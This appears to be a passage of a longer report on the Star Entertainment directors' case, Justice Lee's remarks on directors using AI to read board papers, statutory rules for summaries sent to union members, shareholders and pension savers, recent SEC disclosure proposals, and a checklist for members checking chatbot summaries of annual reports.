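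The result depended partly on what could be proved. The non-executives chose not to give evidence, so the judge had to work largely from minutes, emails and other documents. In *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* (2026), Furness, Jones and colleagues report that he felt "a sense of disquiet" about how little the directors seemed to have pressed management. In June he added, in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (Lee, 2026), that clearing the directors "did not involve any endorsement" of the board's governance. The case therefore doesn't establish that directors are safe from liability whenever a warning is in an appendix.

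In the same judgment he ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years. He ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and banned her for seven years. Both filed appeals on 14 July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026). Martin disputes that a reasonable officer in her position had to tell the board about the money laundering and the cards, as Neilson (2026) reports in *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties*. ASIC has decided not to appeal over the non-executives.

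The appeals appeared to be still undecided in early December 2026. Even if they succeed, the remarks on AI will probably stand, because the findings against the executives did not depend on those remarks. In October the Federal Court of Australia also ruled on penalties for Star's casino companies in *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v The Star Pty Limited* (2026), a separate case about money-laundering law. The court was reluctant to go above A$260 million, according to Neilson's *Star penalty marks first contested AML/CTF issue* (2026). Its ruling cites the penalty judgment on the two executives but not the earlier judgment that discusses AI.

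### Why board papers keep growing

Justice Lee had read many of Star's board papers by the time he wrote his judgment. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes a description of how "a modest bundle of papers designed to assist judgment" had become "an electronic publishing project". Executive summaries sit on top of other summaries, with detailed papers, annexes and technical appendices underneath, and together they are oppressive even though each document may be sensible.

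He put this down partly to what directors expect and partly to the people who prepare the papers. Unless someone makes them choose what to include, they may "chuck in everything", in his words, quoted in Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Information, oversight and modern duty of care*. This protects them if something later goes wrong, because they can show that they told the board.

Researchers who study obfuscation in company reports look for managers who want to hide something. A nervous manager may add 50 pages without that motive, but the effect on the reader can be much the same. Padding also makes it easier for a manager who does want to hide something, because one more appendix attracts no attention.

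Directors cope through what the judge called triage. They read what looks central, scan what might matter and trust the authors to have flagged anything alarming. That trust was misplaced at Star, and a machine summary can repeat the mistake if the model also follows the authors' emphasis.

### What the judge said about AI

According to Shadow AI Watch, the main remarks are in paragraphs 390–396 of the judgment, and paragraph 1956 restates them. Justice Lee thought it would be "jejune", or naive, to deny that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings. He saw considerable potential in it and accepted that "principled and transparent" use could relieve some of the overload.

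Maddocks' *The unread board pack* (2026) lists the conditions he attached. Boards should control any use of AI and be open about it, under a formal policy, instead of allowing "shadow" use by individuals. This applies both to managers who write board papers with AI and to directors who use it to read them. An AI summary is no substitute for reading the papers carefully and questioning them, and using AI poorly may increase a director's legal risk. Directors should also receive papers they can digest without an AI summary. Capital Brief reports that, when he read out his judgment in court, he warned directors against outsourcing their analysis of board papers to AI.

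Law firms have given rather different advice based on these remarks. Maddocks, the firm that compiled the list, sees no clear way for directors to use AI in carrying out their duties, and thinks that those who rely only on its summaries run a significant risk of liability. Ashurst takes the remarks as a signal that using AI is allowed and may sometimes be advisable, provided the board has suitable rules. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Maddocks is mainly warning about directors who read only the summaries.

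The harder case is a director who reads an AI summary first and then only the papers it highlights. This is still triage, but the AI does the sorting. The judge's remarks weigh against this practice if the director never looks at the rest, but he was not ruling on such a director. A future court would presumably ask whether a reasonable person in that job would have relied on the summary, given the risks of the business and what was known about the tool. Australian law also presumes, under certain conditions, that a director's reliance on information or advice from others is reasonable. Nobody invoked that presumption at the Star trial, so the case leaves open whether it could ever cover a chatbot's summary.

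### How directors use AI

The judge recommended a close reading of the AICD's research, *AI Use by Directors and Boards: Early Insights*. Based on interviews with leading practitioners across Australia, it found that directors' use of AI was still limited. Many had no access to a secure company system, faced restrictive policies or worried about the legal risk. Some experimented on their own, ahead of their boards. Interviews are a good way to learn why directors hold back, but they can't show what share of directors paste board papers into a chatbot.

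Surveys don't settle that either. The AICD cites Canadian research in which 86% of directors said AI was not yet part of regular strategy discussions. It also cites a 2025 survey of corporate directors in which two-thirds of boards had not brought AI into their oversight work. Both results concern what boards do together, so they could easily miss a director who uses a chatbot alone before a meeting.

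Most of the AICD's examples use AI to ask better questions rather than to shorten papers. The director Tim Trumper gave an AI model news of a takeover and public information about the company, and asked what the investor Warren Buffett and the business scholar Michael Porter would want to know. Shirley Chowdhary, Pro-Chancellor of the University of Sydney, described strategy sessions in which AI used earlier documents to point out gaps in the board's thinking. These uses are safer than summarising, because a director can ignore a bad question but may never notice that a summary has left out something important.

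Sharry, Hanson and colleagues warn in *The role of AI in corporate governance* (2026) that outsiders may gain access to sensitive material that directors put into an external AI system. The chats may also be disclosed in later court proceedings, where they could show that a director asked only for a summary.

### Too much to read

Star's directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before every meeting, especially when critical papers sometimes arrived minutes beforehand. They had a point, because if a page holds 400 words, the 235-page pack would take more than six hours to read at 250 words a minute. The judge accepted that no rational person could properly evaluate so much material in the time available. Telling directors not to rely on summaries doesn't give them more time, and may encourage them to use AI in secret.

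Justice Lee answered with a principle from an earlier case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), that a board can and must control the information it receives. Directors who get too much should tell managers to send less and to make the important points obvious. Martin was Star's company secretary, and according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, Justice Lee also gave company secretaries a critical role in helping directors engage properly with managers.

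This is a good answer to the complaint about length, since directors have the power to demand better papers. It is less convincing as protection against managers who leave things out, because shorter papers give more power to whoever shortens them. KPMG's findings were lost when the board received a summary instead of the full reports, and the Suncity details were lost when Martin edited a draft. The news of Mr Qin's detention did reach the board, but in the kind of appendix that a stricter editor might have cut.

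A board can reduce that danger by asking for the full document behind any important summary. AI could then be very useful, because a director could give a model both versions of the KPMG findings and ask what the short one had left out. This resembles the source-checking step in the flip-test study. Someone would still have to check the model's answer, and this check only works if the director asks for the full report.

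### Directors and members

Shareholders who read an annual report are one step further from the facts than the board. Managers at Star filtered what reached the directors, who then had to report to shareholders based on what they knew.

But members do not have a director's duty to read. Section 180 applies to directors and other officers, so a shareholder who votes after reading only a chatbot's summary breaks no duty under it. Directors are also paid to read the papers, while members usually read reports in their spare time. The judge's warning about AI summaries is still sensible advice for shareholders.

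If a board paper is too long or too vague, a director can send it back, ask for the consultant's full report or question the executive who wrote it. Most members can't do this, and normally have to work with the published report and whatever further information the law lets them request. So members have a better excuse than directors for relying on a summary, but fewer ways to discover what it left out. They have the small advantage that they can safely give a published report to a chatbot, because it isn't confidential.

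The leaders of other organisations are closer to the position of Star's directors. The executive committee of the invented trade union could ask its staff for the file on the legal claim, while an ordinary member might see only the auditor's paragraph about it. But union officers, charity trustees and pension trustees are subject to different laws, so an Australian judgment about a casino company is at most a guide for them.

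Members can still use the judge's call for openness. Sharry and colleagues suggest that managers should tell directors when they have used AI to prepare board papers, and that directors should say when they use it to read them. A shareholder or union member could ask about both at the annual meeting, and ask who checks the summaries against the full papers.

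## What the law requires a summary for members to keep

Members can't send back a vague report as a board can, but in some cases the law specifies what a short version for them must include. The US rule on pension summaries dates from 1979, and the UK rule on union statements took effect in 1994. The lists of required contents in these rules are a useful standard for machine summaries, because the leaders did not choose what went on them.

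Four of these rules protect quite different facts:

| | UK union statement | UK shortened company report | US pension summary | US risk-factor summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The union | The directors | The plan's administrator, on a set form | The company |
| Leaders' pay | Yes | Yes, for listed companies | No | No |
| Auditor's report | In full | In full only if qualified | Only a note that members can request it | No |
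| Main risks | No | Yes | Only a funding shortfall | Yes |
| How to get the full report | No | Yes | Yes | Not needed, as it is in the same document |
| How to raise a concern | Yes | No | No | No |

### The union statement

*Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, Section 32A* (1992) lets a union write its own statement to members but protects coverage by listing what it must include, such as the auditor's report and the leaders' pay. The section also bars anything inconsistent with the union's annual return, which helps keep the statement faithful to the return.

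The union must also state how much of its income came from members' payments, which gives a partial clue to the building sale in the invented report. If members paid £9.0m of the £10.4m, a careful reader would see that £1.4m came from elsewhere, but not that £0.9m of it was a one-off. This requirement is easy to overlook because the Certification Officer's online guidance omits it from a list of five things the statement must set out, although the Officer also tells unions there to include everything in the official template.

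The rule is weak on comparisons. It requires the general secretary's pay for the year but not for the year before, so the statement would not have to show the 9% rise. A member could work out the rise from the previous year's statement. The union must supply that statement free to any member who asks within two years of the union sending in that year's return. The rule doesn't require membership numbers, so the statement could also leave out the 3% fall.

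The union may add anything it thinks would significantly help members judge its finances. This could include a useful explanation of the building sale, but also one that just makes the sale look good.

### The shortened company report

Section 426 of the Companies Act 2006, *Option to provide strategic report with supplementary material* (2023), lets a company, under certain conditions, send members its strategic report with supplementary material instead of its full accounts and reports. The strategic report is the part of the annual report in which the directors describe the company's strategy, performance and main risks. The company must still send the full accounts and reports to anyone entitled to them who wants them.

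The document sent to members is a selection from the annual report rather than a summary of it. The FRC's *Guidance on the Strategic Report* (2026) explains that members must get the complete strategic report, including any required information that it covers by referring to another part of the annual report. A company that sent only a summary or extracts of the strategic report would break the law. This rule prevents the directors from cutting risks they have already disclosed, but the directors still wrote the strategic report themselves. The auditor must check whether it is consistent with the accounts, but gives no further assurance on it.

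*Companies Act 2006, Section 426A* (2006) requires the company to add some material from outside the strategic report, including a statement that members are seeing only part of the accounts and reports, and instructions for getting the rest. A listed company must also include the table of each director's total pay, which normally shows the previous year's figures too. Members would be able to see a 9% rise from that table, but the union statement does not have to show one.

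The company must also state whether the auditor's report was qualified, meaning that the auditor had a reservation about the accounts. If it was, the company must print the report in full, with anything else members need to understand the qualification. The invented union's auditor only drew attention to the legal claim, which is not a qualification. If the union were a company using this option, it could simply state that the report was unqualified, and members would learn of the claim only if the directors had described it in the strategic report. The union rule is clearly better on this point, because it doesn't let leaders replace the auditor's report with a statement that it was unqualified.

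### The pension form

US pension administrators have much less freedom. They fill in the blanks on a form in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Summary Annual Report* (2014). For a plan that promises a set pension, the administrator must use one of two prescribed sentences to tell savers either that enough money went into the plan to meet the legal minimum, or that "not enough money was contributed" and what the deficit is.

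The administrator therefore has little room to adjust the tone, and can't describe the deficit as "continued progress towards full funding". If the form alone would not summarise the annual report fairly, the administrator must add an explanation, but only after the completed form and under the heading "Additional Explanation".

The form also gives the value of the plan's assets at the start and end of the year, and splits its income into contributions, investment earnings and gains or losses from selling assets. A union summary that split income this way would show the building sale separately from members' payments. In the 2014 edition, however, the figure for asset sales does not apply to small plans.

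The form has no space for the accountant's opinion and only lists the accountant's report among the items in the full annual report. Administrators must list only the items that the latest report contains, so a mention of loans in default is a warning. Savers can get the main financial statements free, pay for copies of the rest, or read the report at the plan's office or the Department of Labor.

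Many savers never receive this form. Plans that promise a set pension and fall under the federal pension insurance rules don't have to send it if they send an annual funding notice instead, according to the Department of Labor's *Reporting and Disclosure Guide for Employee Benefit Plans* (2022). The form is still a good model for a summary, because the person filling it in has to give an answer even when the news is bad.

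### The summary of risk factors

Since 2020, a US company whose risk-factor section runs to more than 15 pages has had to put a summary of the main risks near the front of its annual report. This requirement is in Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main rulebook on what companies must disclose. The summary must consist of short bullet points or numbered statements and can't exceed two pages, so the summary of a 30-page section can be at most about 7% of the section's length.

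The company decides which risks are the main ones and how specific to be about them. It could probably comply with a line as vague as "we depend on third-party suppliers". Item 105 discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and requires any they do list to go at the end under a separate heading. That helps a reader skip boilerplate, but it doesn't make the descriptions of the remaining risks more precise.

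A chatbot that gives extra weight to the start of a document may base its list of risks on these two pages. The member would then read a reworded list of the risks the company chose to feature.

### Summaries that members make themselves

None of these four rules covers a summary that a member makes with a chatbot. Each rule applies to the organisation that reports or to the people who run it, not to an investment app that summarises filings for its customers or the AI company whose model writes the summary. The FRC's guidance doesn't change this, because it is non-mandatory and addresses the people who prepare strategic reports. Other laws, such as those against misleading customers, might apply to a platform, but they may not help a member much if every sentence in the summary is true and it leaves out a pay rise.

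The rules for a summary that the law requires still apply if the leaders use an LLM to write it. A union could draft its statement with a chatbot, but it would still have to include the auditor's report in full and make the figures match its return. If it sent members different versions, perhaps tailored by an LLM, it would have to send the Certification Officer a copy of each. A member comparing two chatbot summaries has no such record to consult.

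A company using the section 426 option couldn't replace its strategic report with a machine summary, but it could send one as an extra. The FRC's guidance allows additional summaries of the full annual report if the directors consider them appropriate. Many members would presumably read a half-page summary and skip the strategic report, and section 426A doesn't specify what the extra summary must contain. Lawmakers could require any added summary to state the same facts about pay and the auditor's report as the supplementary material.

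Members can also lose these protections by summarizing the statement themselves. If a union member pastes the statutory statement into a chatbot and asks for a three-sentence summary, nothing requires the summary to include the auditor's report. It is better to read the statement directly and use the chatbot for the much longer documents it is based on.

### The SEC's plans to shorten disclosure

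The UK option shortens what a company sends out but keeps the full report available. In 1995 the SEC proposed letting US companies send shareholders abbreviated financial statements, but it dropped the plan. Some of its 2026 proposals would go further and remove information from companies' disclosures altogether.

*Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), by SEC chairman Paul Atkins, invited comments by 13 April on how to focus the rules on material information, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. In May the SEC proposed letting companies report earnings twice a year instead of every quarter, according to the CHRO Association's *SEC's Proxy Overhaul Comes in Waves* (2026).

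Two further proposals followed on 16 September, both about the papers that companies send to shareholders before a vote. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains that a company would no longer have to deliver a separate annual report if it had already filed its 10-K. The SEC considers the two documents largely redundant. The Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that annual reports are easier to find, usually easier to read and sometimes contain extra information. If shareholders have only the 10-K, more of them may ask a chatbot to explain it. The change would also have some benefit, because shareholders would see less of the managers' favourable presentation.

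The SEC also wants to end the federal rule that lets eligible shareholders put their own proposals in the company's voting papers. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, Atkins (2026) argues that the states, not the SEC, have the authority to decide which subjects shareholders may vote on. He denies that the SEC is trying to silence shareholders. But the Pulitzer Center reports that no state currently requires companies to include such proposals, so the change could let managers decide whether to include them.

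This could make dissent much harder to find. The SEC also proposes letting a company vote on a proposal it left out of its papers, on behalf of shareholders who appointed it as their proxy. The company would have to describe the proposal briefly, say how it planned to vote and give shareholders a box to tick if they objected. Members would then be relying on their leaders' summary of a criticism of those leaders. A chatbot that read only the company's papers could not recover the shareholder's original argument.

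On 13 November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the rules on disclosing executives' pay. Companies would typically give details for two executives, the chief executive and the finance chief, instead of five or more. They would have to report an executive's perks only if these totalled at least $150,000, up from $10,000. The SEC expects investors to get clearer and shorter disclosures that still include material perks.

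Liu and Liu's results suggest that shorter disclosures might help machine summaries, because cutting repetition and boilerplate could give the remaining warnings more weight. But shareholders may need the pay figures for three executives to judge whether the board is controlling pay, and if those figures are cut from the disclosure, no prompt can recover them.

The pay proposal is not yet law. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), companies should prepare their 2027 voting papers under the current rules. If the SEC adopted the changes in 2027, companies whose financial year matches the calendar year could first use them in 2028 and would have to in 2029.

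### A checklist for members

The four rules can be turned into questions for a chatbot that has the full report:

1. What was the total income this year and last year, and how much came from selling assets or other one-off sources?
2. What pay and benefits did each leader receive this year and last year?
3. What is the auditor's opinion, and to which matters does the auditor draw attention?
4. What are the main risks, including any shortage of money to meet commitments?
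5. How can members get more information or raise a concern?

For each answer, the member should ask for the exact passage and its page number, and then open that page. The table compares what the invented union's statement would have to include with what these questions should find in its full report:

| Fact | Required in the union's statement? | Found by the checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Income fell without the building sale | Only a clue, from the figure for members' payments | Yes, question 1 |
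| (c) Membership fell 3% | No | No |
| (d) The general secretary's pay rose 9% | This year's pay, but not the rise | Yes, question 2 |
| (e) The auditor highlighted a legal claim | Yes, in the auditor's report | Yes, question 3 |

The right-hand column holds only if the chatbot answers correctly, so it's important to open the page and check. The words around a figure will usually show whether the chatbot has attached it to the wrong item. Page numbers can be slightly out, because the printed number often differs from the page's position in the file. If the passage isn't there, the member can search for a distinctive phrase from it, and if that also fails, the question is still unanswered.

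An answer such as "the auditor raised no concerns" is harder to check, because there is no passage to look up. The pension form shows a way round this. Its administrator must choose between two sentences about funding, so the subject can't be left out. Question 3 similarly asks for the auditor's opinion, which exists whether the news is good or bad. A member who asked only "Are there any problems?" might get a "no" with nothing to check. Even with question 3, it is worth reading the auditor's report itself, because the chatbot could quote the opinion accurately but miss the paragraph about the legal claim.

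The checklist misses (c) because none of the four rules requires comparing membership with the year before. The pension form has a blank for the number of people in the plan, but only for the end of the current year. A union member could add a question about membership, and a charity donor might ask how many people were helped, but they have to think of it first. It may help to ask more generally which figures got worse since last year.

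None of the rules specifically requires a summary to report votes against the leaders either, so members should add a question about the results of recent votes and any formal complaints. They could also ask which statements change the meaning of the headline figures, a question adapted from the context prompt in Lee and colleagues' study. Anyone who also wants the chatbot's opinion of the leaders should probably ask for it last, as Liu and Liu's results on restatement suggest.

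The checklist takes perhaps 20 minutes, but it is only a proposal based on the rules and the experiments, and it needs testing on real reports.

### How to test summaries of union and pension reports

Results from listed companies may not hold for a union's return or a pension plan's annual report, which are largely standard forms. A model might find the general secretary's pay more easily in a labelled box than in a 150,000-word report. But models that draw more on narrative than on tables could do badly on a document that is mostly figures.

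The statutory summaries would make it unusually easy to test how well chatbots summarize these reports. The Code of Federal Regulations includes a table that matches each figure in the pension summary to a line in the plan's full annual return. Researchers could collect the returns of plans with a funding shortfall, ask several chatbots for an ordinary summary of each and count how many summaries mention the shortfall. They would already know which fact was important, where it appeared and the correct amount, so they wouldn't need an LLM to judge the summaries.

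Researchers could compare chatbot summaries of unions' annual returns with the leaders' own summaries, which are the statements that unions give to members. The Certification Officer publishes information from the returns, and each union must also send in its statement. The union's statement should cover pay and the auditor's report much better than the chatbot's summary, because the law prescribes its contents. The comparison would be more interesting for facts that the union may leave out, such as a fall in membership. Charity and local government reports would need a similar list of essential facts, ideally drawn up by people other than the trustees or councillors whose work the reports describe.
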